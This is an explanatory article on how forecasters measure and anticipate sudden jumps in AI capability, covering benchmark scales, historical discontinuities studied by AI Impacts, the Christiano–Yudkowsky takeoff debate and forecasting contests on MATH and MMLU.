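# How Forecasters Track and Anticipate Sudden Jumps in AI Capability

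## What counts as a jump, and how AI progress is put on a scale

AI forecasting means estimating how fast AI is improving and when it will gain particular abilities. Forecasters have underestimated progress several times. In August 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd joined the forecasting panel LEAP and predicted that the best AI system would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models.) He did not expect 97% until 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) conceded that systems had reached 94% by September 2026, more than three years early.

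A miss like that could have several causes. The forecaster may have misjudged a rate of progress that was fast and steady all along. There may have been a jump, a one-off gain that puts a new system well above the existing trend, after which the old rate may resume. Or there may have been an acceleration, a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Statisticians call a jump a level shift and an acceleration a slope change. The breakpoint is the date at which a fitted trend line changes level or slope.

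Forecasters can keep using the old rate of progress after a jump, starting from the higher level, but if they keep using it after an acceleration, their forecasts fall further behind every month. Todd's diagnosis points mainly to acceleration. Progress had sped up in 2024, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last, and Todd's numbers often fell halfway between the two trends. The faster pace did last, so the 94% need not be a jump, even though it looked sudden.

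AI Impacts, a research group that collected historical cases of sudden technological progress, measured the size of a jump in years: the time the previous trend would have needed to make the same gain, minus the time the gain actually took. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year when a new development took it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. The group reported only jumps of ten years or more. It also excluded a measure's first step up from zero because, as *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) notes, that step would count as infinitely many years of progress.

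Two of the group's other rules work well for AI. First, its researchers called a jump "robust" only if it clearly departed from an established trend, because a new point off the line is not very surprising when the old points were scattered too. Second, they did not conclude from a single jump that the rate had changed, and started a new, faster trend line only after two jumps in a row. The ten-year threshold is a poor fit for AI because the trend lines in question are only a few years old, and a jump of even a few months is worth knowing about.

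Few organisations measure AI progress. Epoch AI, a research institute, collects benchmark results and combines them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus gather predictions from many people and track how they change. In government, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models. Developers also test their own systems before release. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) judge developers best placed to track how much of AI research is now done by AI.

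### How a benchmark score rises

A benchmark can be used to distinguish models only within a limited range of ability. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better. The far more recent o1 and o3 would probably both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older and easier test. A benchmark is saturated when models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. METR has run into a similar problem with its own tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

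Between floor and ceiling the score follows an S-shaped path: flat, then steep, then flat again. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the path with a logistic function:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point, and it varies a good deal between benchmarks. Epoch compares WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, with ARC-AGI, which is equally difficult but has a steep slope. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the ECI should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Someone who watched only ARC-AGI would probably report a jump, even though the model's improvement is the same in both cases.

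The slope also determines how long a test stays useful. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI puts the recent pace of the best models at 14 points a year, so that rise would take them two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI. This difference is a good reason to combine many benchmarks before looking for a break in the trend. Trend lines usually include only frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time.

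Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is one driver of AI capability. A scaling law is a fitted formula linking a model's error to its size, data or training compute. These formulas typically have diminishing returns, so each further reduction in error requires multiplying the compute. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern on their capability scale, where scores rose roughly with the logarithm of compute. Their average fit implies that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, or about eight months of progress at the frontier's rate of 0.55 units a year. This figure is rough because the fit uses three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each.

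Regularities like these make steady progress a natural default, but they are not enough to predict when a particular skill will appear. Researchers also disagree about emergent abilities, which smaller models appear to lack and larger ones show.

New training methods, as well as more compute, can raise AI capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Developers train such models to work through a problem at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) associates their arrival with a one-off jump and a faster trend, so a single breakpoint can mark both.

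### The same scores on three axes

Besides underrating the new pace, Todd acknowledged mistakenly treating a rise from 2% to 4% more like one from 10% to 12%. On a logarithmic curve, it is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

Percent correct is the simplest axis, with equal distances for equal numbers of extra problems solved. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so every doubling covers the same distance. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, stretch both ends of the percent-correct scale and straighten the S-curve. In Epoch's formula, the log-odds of the score are a(C − D), which rises in a straight line with capability.

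FrontierMath scores show how much the choice matters. Epoch AI puts the best score at 2.0% before OpenAI's o3 model, 24% after it and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Todd gives 94% for September 2026.

| Step in the best score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 24% (o3) | 22 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 24% to 40.7% (end of 2025) | 17 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 40.7% to 94% (September 2026) | 53 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

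The 2026 jump is the largest in percentage points, but in doublings it is only a third the size of the largest jump, which came with o3. The two jumps are nearly equal in log-odds.

The test also changed. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% across its first three tiers of difficulty, and a corrected second version followed. If the 40.7% comes from the first version, the highest attainable score was about 57%, and the best model had already reached about 71% of that. The last step would then be about 23 points instead of 53.

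The size of a jump still depends on the choice of scale when it is measured in years of progress, because the forecaster has to choose which trend line to extend. Suppose a score rises from 10% to 20% in one year and to 40% in the next. A forecaster who extends a straight line in percentage points expected 30%, and sees a full year of extra progress. One who expected the score to double again sees no jump. A straight line in log-odds predicts 36%, which means the 40% score arrived about eleven weeks early.

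Log-odds suit the S-curve best of the three, but they cause problems near the ceiling. A rise from 99% to 99.9% counts for as much as one from 24% to 76%, and a perfect score has no finite value. Epoch therefore treats 100% as 99.9% before fitting the index. Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the details of this step affect the index.

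Gregory Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals. A scale needs them to show how much better one model is than another, just as each extra degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat. Benchmarks can usually rank models, but they cannot reliably measure the gaps between them. In two of the most popular charts, the ECI rises in close to a straight line while METR's time horizons grow exponentially, and Lewis regards the two as essentially the same picture with a transformed axis. A fit between the two kinds of measure by Ho and colleagues supports this. A steady gain of 0.55 units a year on their scale, the forerunner of the ECI, corresponds to time horizons that grow about 7.6-fold each year.

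The ranking of AI models can depend on the subject being tested. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but 164 to Fable's 167 on software engineering.

Trend lines can still be useful, but anyone claiming a jump needs to say which axis it appears on. A jump that appears on only one axis is weak evidence that anything unusual happened.

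### Telling a jump from a change of slope

Suppose the frontier on an index rises 10 points a year, and a new model scores 8 points above the trend line. The jump is equal to 0.8 years of progress, or nearly ten months. If nothing else changes, later frontier models keep improving at 10 points a year and stay 8 points above the old trend line.

Now suppose no single model stands out, but the rate of progress doubles to 20 points a year. After three months the frontier has gained 5 points, 2.5 more than it would have under the old trend.

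| Months after the change | Lead over the old line after an 8-point jump | Lead over the old line if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 5 |
| 9 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 8 | 10 |

The doubling is a much bigger event because its lead keeps growing, but it is very hard to detect in the first few months. Epoch's scores for recent frontier models have an error of about 3 points either way, which is larger than a lead of 2.5 points. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. By nine months the lead is large enough to notice, but a forecaster with only one model to look at could easily mistake it for an 8-point jump. Telling a growing lead from a constant one takes several models, and record-setting models are scarce. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models is based on 13 of them over 21 months, so there are typically only one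 or two in three months.

Models also scatter around the line even when the trend hasn't changed, so Epoch publishes a band that should contain the next record-setting model 90% of the time. In June 2026, the band's upper edge was 5 points above the line. At the doubled rate in the example, the frontier would take six months to climb that far.

More data can reduce the time needed to detect an acceleration, but with a risk of false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark results for many models and tested whether their method could detect a doubling in the rate of progress. Under moderate noise, it did so within two to three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulated histories in which the rate of progress had not changed, and in as many as 54% under some settings. They recommend using the method to prompt further investigation, alongside other evidence.

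In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described as above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models released up to June, extended to November, gives about 168. The 6-point difference equals roughly five months of progress at 14 points a year and puts the model at the upper edge of the 90% band. The comparison is approximate because Epoch has since changed how it fits the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The score could reflect a jump or the start of a steeper trend, and the next few frontier models should help show which.

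## Before 2021: historical base rates and the dispute over smooth progress

Before 2021, few AI abilities had a record long enough to extrapolate, so researchers looked at other technologies to estimate how likely a jump was. Forecasters call this reference-class forecasting. They choose a class of comparable past cases, count how often the event happened in them, and use that frequency, the base rate, as a starting estimate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept extending until April 2020, was an attempt to assemble such a class for jumps.

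### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

The group first collected about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped, through posts on Facebook and Quora, private conversations and a bounty. Its researchers also searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt turns. They never started or never finished work on around fifty of the suggested trends. The published collection has 21 case studies covering 38 trends.

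AI Impacts had to choose what to measure in each case. A better cotton gin might raise the amount of cotton a worker cleans in a day, lower the cost of cleaned cotton or affect the number of injuries, and these can change very differently. In practice, the choice depended heavily on what data the researchers could find. They excluded metrics likely to jump for uninteresting reasons, including obscure ones constructed to contain a jump and ones nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

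The researchers then calculated the past rate of progress as the average rate between the latest record and an earlier one, rather than fitting a line through all the data. They used their own judgement to decide where the current trend had started and whether it looked linear or exponential, leaning towards exponential when in doubt. They used that rate to calculate the size of each jump in years. Because the calculation subtracts the time that actually passed, a trend that stalls for a century and then makes up all the lost ground at once counts as having no jump.

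Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, are a good worked example. Physicists discovered the first, mercury, in 1911. It worked below 4.2 kelvin (K), and they have since found others that work at higher temperatures. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the record at 35 K in 1986 and 93 K in 1987, when researchers discovered the ceramic YBa2Cu3O7.

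Past rate: (35 − 4.2) / 75 years = 0.41 K a year

New progress: (93 − 35) / 0.41 = 141 years

Jump: 141 − 1 = 140 years of progress at once

A researcher judged this jump a clear departure from the old trend, so it counted as robust. The 35 K record had surprised physicists, whose theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30 K, but it was only 26 years ahead of the trend. Expert surprise and a jump in the data can each occur without the other.

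### Ten large jumps

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported ten events that each produced a robust jump of more than 100 years. Five more events produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 beat the extrapolated trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too sparse or noisy for that to be remarkable. (Grace puts the number of trends at 37 in one place and 38 in another.)

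| Event | Metric | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
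| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
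| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

The 1919 flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could compete for the fastest Atlantic crossing until its range reached about 1,600 miles. The Wright brothers' first aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. By the time aircraft had the range, they were about four times as fast as the best liners, so the record for the crossing rose by sixteen years of aircraft improvement at once.

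Ballistic missiles followed the same pattern. They coast for most of their flight, so they must go very fast to cross an ocean at all, and the first one to do so was bound to be much faster than aircraft. Grace thinks someone watching the trends could have forecast this jump, because rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds. A broad metric, such as the fastest ocean crossing, can jump suddenly when a narrower trend that has been rising steadily overtakes the previous leader.

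Whether nuclear weapons were a sudden jump depends almost entirely on the metric. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives went from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power, or two doublings. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a further eleven doublings. At 500 years per doubling, that is 5,500 years of progress, and AI Impacts' less rounded data give about 7,000. On power per dollar, the group's *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that each extra early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, compared with about $10,400 per ton for TNT itself. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but it gives no sign of a leap in cost-effectiveness.

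The choice of curve can matter as much as the choice of metric. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship, the Great Eastern, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on Royal Navy warships. But warship sizes followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that grows ever steeper and approaches infinity at a finite date. Against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early.

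Jumps and accelerations often came together. By Grace's quick count, 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, the superconductor temperature record rose by 5.7 K a year after 1987, about fourteen times the earlier rate. Grace concluded that anyone who sees a jump should think further fast progress more likely, but warned that nobody had checked the pattern properly. Some of the overlap probably comes from the method. When a trend steepens and records are years apart, the first record after the change lies well above the old trend line, so it counts as a jump even if progress was never sudden.

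### Image recognition, chess and Go

The investigation covered two AI trends, and neither had a jump of ten years or more.

One was the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. In 2010 and 2011 every entrant got at least 25% of the images wrong. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet got 16.4% wrong, while its rivals still got at least 25% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measured a jump of three years' progress on the raw error rate, four on its logarithm and six on its reciprocal. The group preferred the last two scales because halving a 2% error rate should be much harder than getting from 50% to 49%. But the contest was only two years old, so the shape of the earlier curve was unknown. AlexNet's jump fell short of the ten-year threshold but was still large relative to such a short record.

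Chess has a much longer record. The rating of the best program on a Swedish list rose smoothly between 1984 and 2018, except in 2008, when it was four years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to better than any human. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) reports that the same progress in Go took more than 30 years and dates superhuman play to 2017.

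Those long climbs do not rule out a jump near the end, and many people thought AlphaGo was one. The Google DeepMind system beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. The president of the British Go Association called it a "large, sudden jump in strength", and some experts had expected such a result to take another decade or more. AI Impacts did not include Go among its trends, but *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) examined how much of the gain remained after accounting for money and effort.

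Much of AlphaGo's improvement over earlier Go programs came from hardware. Its largest version ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, reportedly far more computing power than any earlier Go program had used. A version with 48 CPUs and one GPU was only slightly stronger than the best existing programs. Extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from around 2,200, an amateur's level, to well over 3,000, a professional's. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook's competing effort had one or two.

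Brundage also found that one earlier forecast had done well. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counted as one year off. Progress then slowed for a while, so a forecaster who repeated the extrapolation in early 2015 would probably have given a later date. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo may have been a few years early compared with a trend set by small teams using modest hardware, and that forecasters should have allowed for someone spending much more. That explains the jump, but predicting when a machine would beat a professional still required foreseeing DeepMind's budget as well as the progress in algorithms.

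### What base rate the cases support

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one robust jump of more than a century of progress. This share is too high as a base rate for technology in general because the researchers looked for trends that seemed abrupt. AI Impacts says its collection gives, at most, a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. Later work that draws on these cases can have the same bias. One reader of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected that it relied heavily on them.

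The frequency also depends on the unit. On average, large robust jumps occurred in about 0.1% of a trend's years and made up 1.4% of its new data points and 14% of its total progress. The 14% is probably the most relevant figure for forecasting whether AI will reach a given level suddenly, because it is the chance that a randomly chosen level of progress arrived in one of these jumps. The yearly rate is very uncertain. When the researchers pooled the years of every metric, they got about 0.02%, even though they also counted small and doubtful jumps, because some series begin thousands of years ago with hardly any data.

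Grace came to think that large jumps were more common than she had believed, "though still not that common". The numbers support little more than that, especially for AI, where much smaller jumps matter.

A deeper objection is that jumps may occur mainly in things nobody is working hard to improve. AI Impacts sorted its metrics in a way that allows a partial test of this. It separated "features", which are good to have but not the main purpose (such as a ship's size), from "performance" metrics, which are close to that purpose (such as the amount of cotton a worker cleans in a day). It also separated usable products from technical quantities such as the brightness of a light source.

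| Type of metric | Trends | All jumps | Jumps of over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Product features had 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all the other metrics together. The gap is partly due to double counting, since the Empire State Building, for example, counts as a jump in four overlapping height trends. Still, none of the performance metrics had a large jump, which fits the objection, though six trends are a small sample. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers an explanation: people who care about a metric search hard for improvements, and there are usually many small ones to find.

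There are exceptions. People badly wanted a transatlantic telegraph and a non-stop transatlantic flight, and both produced jumps equal to several centuries of progress at the earlier rate. The businessman Cyrus Field spent years and a good deal of his own money on the telegraph, and a newspaper had offered a large prize for the flight. Grace left the effect of effort an open question.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

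Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had a long argument centred on the same question. They disagreed about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from useful to transforming the world.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that the change would probably be continuous. He made the claim testable by predicting that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year it takes 23 years. Christiano's "slow takeoff" would therefore be very fast by historical standards, despite its name, and would have large effects before the most powerful systems existed.

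Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody will usually build it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI would still be enormously valuable. If a company could raise some sum to train an AI able to take over the world, he reasoned, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much, trained an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and made huge profits for six months. With many investors and developers looking for such opportunities, a single project is unlikely to make a huge gain in one step, because others would probably have captured part of it earlier.

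Human evolution is the obvious counterexample to smooth progress. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, but only humans build power stations. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for that kind of usefulness, and that properties nobody is optimising often change abruptly. AI developers would optimise for usefulness, so he expected it to rise much more steadily. He also thought that past AI applications had depended relatively little on single key insights. Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

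In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in an online discussion that he and Christiano published as a transcript. He accepted that every powerful system would have precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology would have even 10% of the impact. As examples, he said that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower, and that no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas had handled a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. He also argued that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it added only a little to existing AI technology.

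Yudkowsky's clearest illustration is a nuclear pile, a stack of uranium in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. Whether the reaction grows or shrinks depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. After 10,000 rounds, a factor of 0.999 shrinks the reaction to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while a factor of 1.001 makes it grow about 22,000-fold. The builders may add uranium in small, even steps and see little change until the factor passes 1. He thought AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold.

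Yudkowsky also read the evolutionary evidence differently. A fairly small set of genetic changes to an ape brain, selected for tasks like chipping stone and outwitting rivals, also made nuclear physics possible. He concluded that some designs open up whole fields of ability at once, regardless of what evolution was selecting for. In his view, developers might find such a design after years of steady gains from shallower methods, and the smooth curve for those methods would not indicate when.

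He also expected little warning from the economy. He thought regulation, bureaucracy and slow adoption would keep weaker AI from changing world output much, so growth would stay close to normal until an AI was powerful enough to get around those obstacles. He accused Christiano of treating smooth progress as the default and then explaining away each exception, while using competitive manufacturing industries as an unstated reference class.

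The AI Impacts cases give some support to both Christiano and Yudkowsky, but do not settle their dispute. Christiano's expectation fits the absence of large jumps in product performance and the smooth record in chess. The Atlantic crossings look more like Yudkowsky's thresholds, though Grace thought a forecaster watching rocket speeds could have predicted the missile. The 7,000-year jump in explosive power supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, pointed out that his analogy concerns a single pile going from inert to highly reactive, which is separate from the leap in weapons. AI Impacts attributed that leap mainly to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

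Christiano's argument about profits has held up fairly well as a generalisation. Steven Byrnes, who defends the idea of a sudden takeoff in *Foom and Doom 1*, concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely go undiscovered for years and then arrive in a single breakthrough. His exceptions are minor inventions, such as wheels on suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat. They show that an easy improvement can go unnoticed for years, but they involved far fewer people searching and far less money than AI does.

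| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Doubles over four years before it first doubles in one | Grows at about its usual rate until AI suddenly overturns everything |
| The systems just before the most powerful ones | Already very profitable and disruptive | Similar technology with far less impact, perhaps only months or hours earlier |
| Where to expect sudden gains | Mostly in abilities that few people were trying to improve | Also in abilities that many people were pursuing, once a design crosses a threshold |
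| AlphaGo | A smaller jump than Yudkowsky supposed | A break in the trend from a small technical change |

If Christiano is right, a forecaster's best guide is a trend that many well-funded people are trying to push up, and weak but profitable versions of an ability give early warning of stronger ones. Yudkowsky's view implies that such trends can be perfectly accurate about the abilities they measure and still not show when a new ability will arrive. The mere existence of precursors is poor evidence for either view, since Yudkowsky also expected that people would always be able to find some afterwards. Better evidence would be how long before the main advance they appeared and how much they could do.

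Most of these predictions concern a world with far more powerful AI than existed in 2021, so they were hard to score in the meantime. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed even about AlphaGo, a past event with published ratings. In another conversation that September, which Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky also published, Christiano told Yudkowsky that he was overestimating the jump. Christiano asked him to predict the shape of a graph of chess-engine strength over time, and whether the arrival of neural networks would be noticeable on it. The two eventually agreed on one nearer-term test, a bet about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

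## 2021 to 2023: code and image generation outrun the first forecasts

From 2021, forecasters made much narrower predictions about AI than Christiano's and Yudkowsky's. They named a benchmark, a date and a range of scores, so anyone could check the predictions a year later. Their first predictions about language models were much too low.

### Codex and AlphaCode

In July 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a GPT language model further trained on 159 GB of Python code from GitHub. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports its results on HumanEval, a new benchmark of 164 short programming problems. Each problem describes what a function should do, and the model's code must pass about eight automatic tests on average. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held answers to many existing ones. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems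 on the first attempt, while GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model, solved none.

Forecasters can't express this gain in years of progress because HumanEval was released with Codex, so there were no earlier scores from which to draw a trend. Other models' scores suggest that much of the gain came from the training data. GPT-J, an open model whose training text was about 8% code, solved 11.4% of the problems, while a Codex model with a twentieth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) solved 13.2%. GPT-3 scored zero largely because OpenAI had not trained it specifically to program.

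The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated the chance that at least one of k attempts would succeed:

pass@k = average over problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k attempts fail. A problem the model gets right 10 times in 200 counts as 5% solved with one attempt and 99.9% solved with a hundred. Codex's overall score rose from 28.8% with one attempt to 70.2% with a hundred.

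The model's error in predicting the next piece of code followed a scaling law, falling by about 26% with every tenfold increase in size. The share of problems solved followed an S-curve, so forecasters could not use the scaling law alone to predict when models would start passing the tests. This difference between the two trends later became part of the debate over emergent abilities.

DeepMind's AlphaCode, announced in early 2022, was built to solve programming contest problems, which require entrants to devise an algorithm and write a whole program. Earlier models had solved about 1% to 5% of such problems. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, trained a model first on 715 GB of code, then on past contest problems. For each new problem, the system generated many programs, discarded any that failed the examples in the problem statement, grouped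 the rest by behaviour and submitted at most ten. It solved 34.2% of the problems in a new test set. In ten simulated contests on Codeforces, it finished, on average, just below the middle of the field.

The older scores probably overstate the earlier models' ability, because they come from different problem sets in which 30% or more of the programs that passed were wrong. Without the special training and selection steps, AlphaCode's model performed about as well as Codex. As with AlphaGo, much of the improvement came from a well-resourced team putting more effort and computation into a problem than others had.

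Surveys by AI Impacts are the best record of what experts had expected. According to a 2023 review of them by the blog Planned Obsolescence, the experts surveyed in 2016 underestimated progress in language and programming and overestimated it in games and robotics. In mid-2022, experts still thought AI was years from writing a school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it a few months later.

HumanEval was a useful test for a little over two years. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists GPT-4 at 67% as measured by OpenAI and 82% by another measurement, while systems that let GPT-4 revise its answers scored up to 94.4%. Developers moved on to harder tests such as SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems from software projects. The best score on that test at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI. By the second half of 2026, people were testing whether a model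 could build a whole game from one paragraph of instructions. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, a simple game was probably within reach, but not a text adventure with ten hours of play as good as the best human-written ones.

### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, launched a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, giving a full probability distribution for every score. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. Something Something v2 tests video recognition, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether a model can label photographs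 subtly altered to mislead it.

| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Actual score | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

If the four questions were independent, well-judged 90% intervals would miss two or more of them only about 5% of the time.

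The MATH result, 50.3%, was far above the forecast range. The best score was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the crowd expected it to rise by about 6 points, but it rose by 43. Planned Obsolescence reports that the forecasters thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely. Their medians for later years were 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so the result came nearly three years earlier than they expected.

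The score came from Minerva, a Google language model. Google trained it further on mathematical text, had it write out its working, and took the most common answer from many attempts. Size was a smaller factor. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022) notes that the largest version, with 540 billion parameters, scored only 7 points higher than a version with 62 billion. The smaller version's score would also have been far outside the forecasters' range.

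Google published Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the questions closed. If it had been published a day later, the official score would have been about 7%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters would then have done reasonably well in the first year but very badly in the second.

The small prizes and Hypermind's software, which did not let people enter very wide distributions, may explain some of the error, but they cannot explain all of it. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who had predicted slower progress than the crowd, said afterwards that the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even if he could have entered any distribution. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to predict MATH scores in 2026, without those software limits. Minerva reached around the group's 75th percentile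 for 2026 four years early. Steinhardt had found the Hypermind forecasts surprisingly optimistic.

The next round went better for some forecasters. In July 2022, after Minerva's result was known, Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023. He later scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). Accuracy on MATH reached 69.6%, which was at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did.

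Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU badly again. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining the strengths of two existing models should already give 74.2%. In a separate tournament that summer, superforecasters (generalists with strong records) initially gave only a 5% chance that a model would score above 55% on MATH by 2024. They had apparently not taken Minerva's result into account. AI experts in the same tournament did better, which reversed Steinhardt's impression from the year before. He suspected that experts think harder about a formal forecast than about a casual remark.

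### Why the forecasts were too low

MATH scores were hard to forecast partly because they were still on the flat start of the S-curve. A gain of 0.6 in log-odds takes a model from 3.9% to 6.9%, while the same gain in the middle of the curve takes it from 43% to 57%. For the next two gains of that size after 6.9%, a straight line through the first step predicts 10% and then 13%. The curve gives 12% and then 20%, and the gap keeps growing.

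The MATH paper had reported that scores were rising very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as bigger models. Minerva's methods partly supported that conclusion, but they arrived within eighteen months of the paper.

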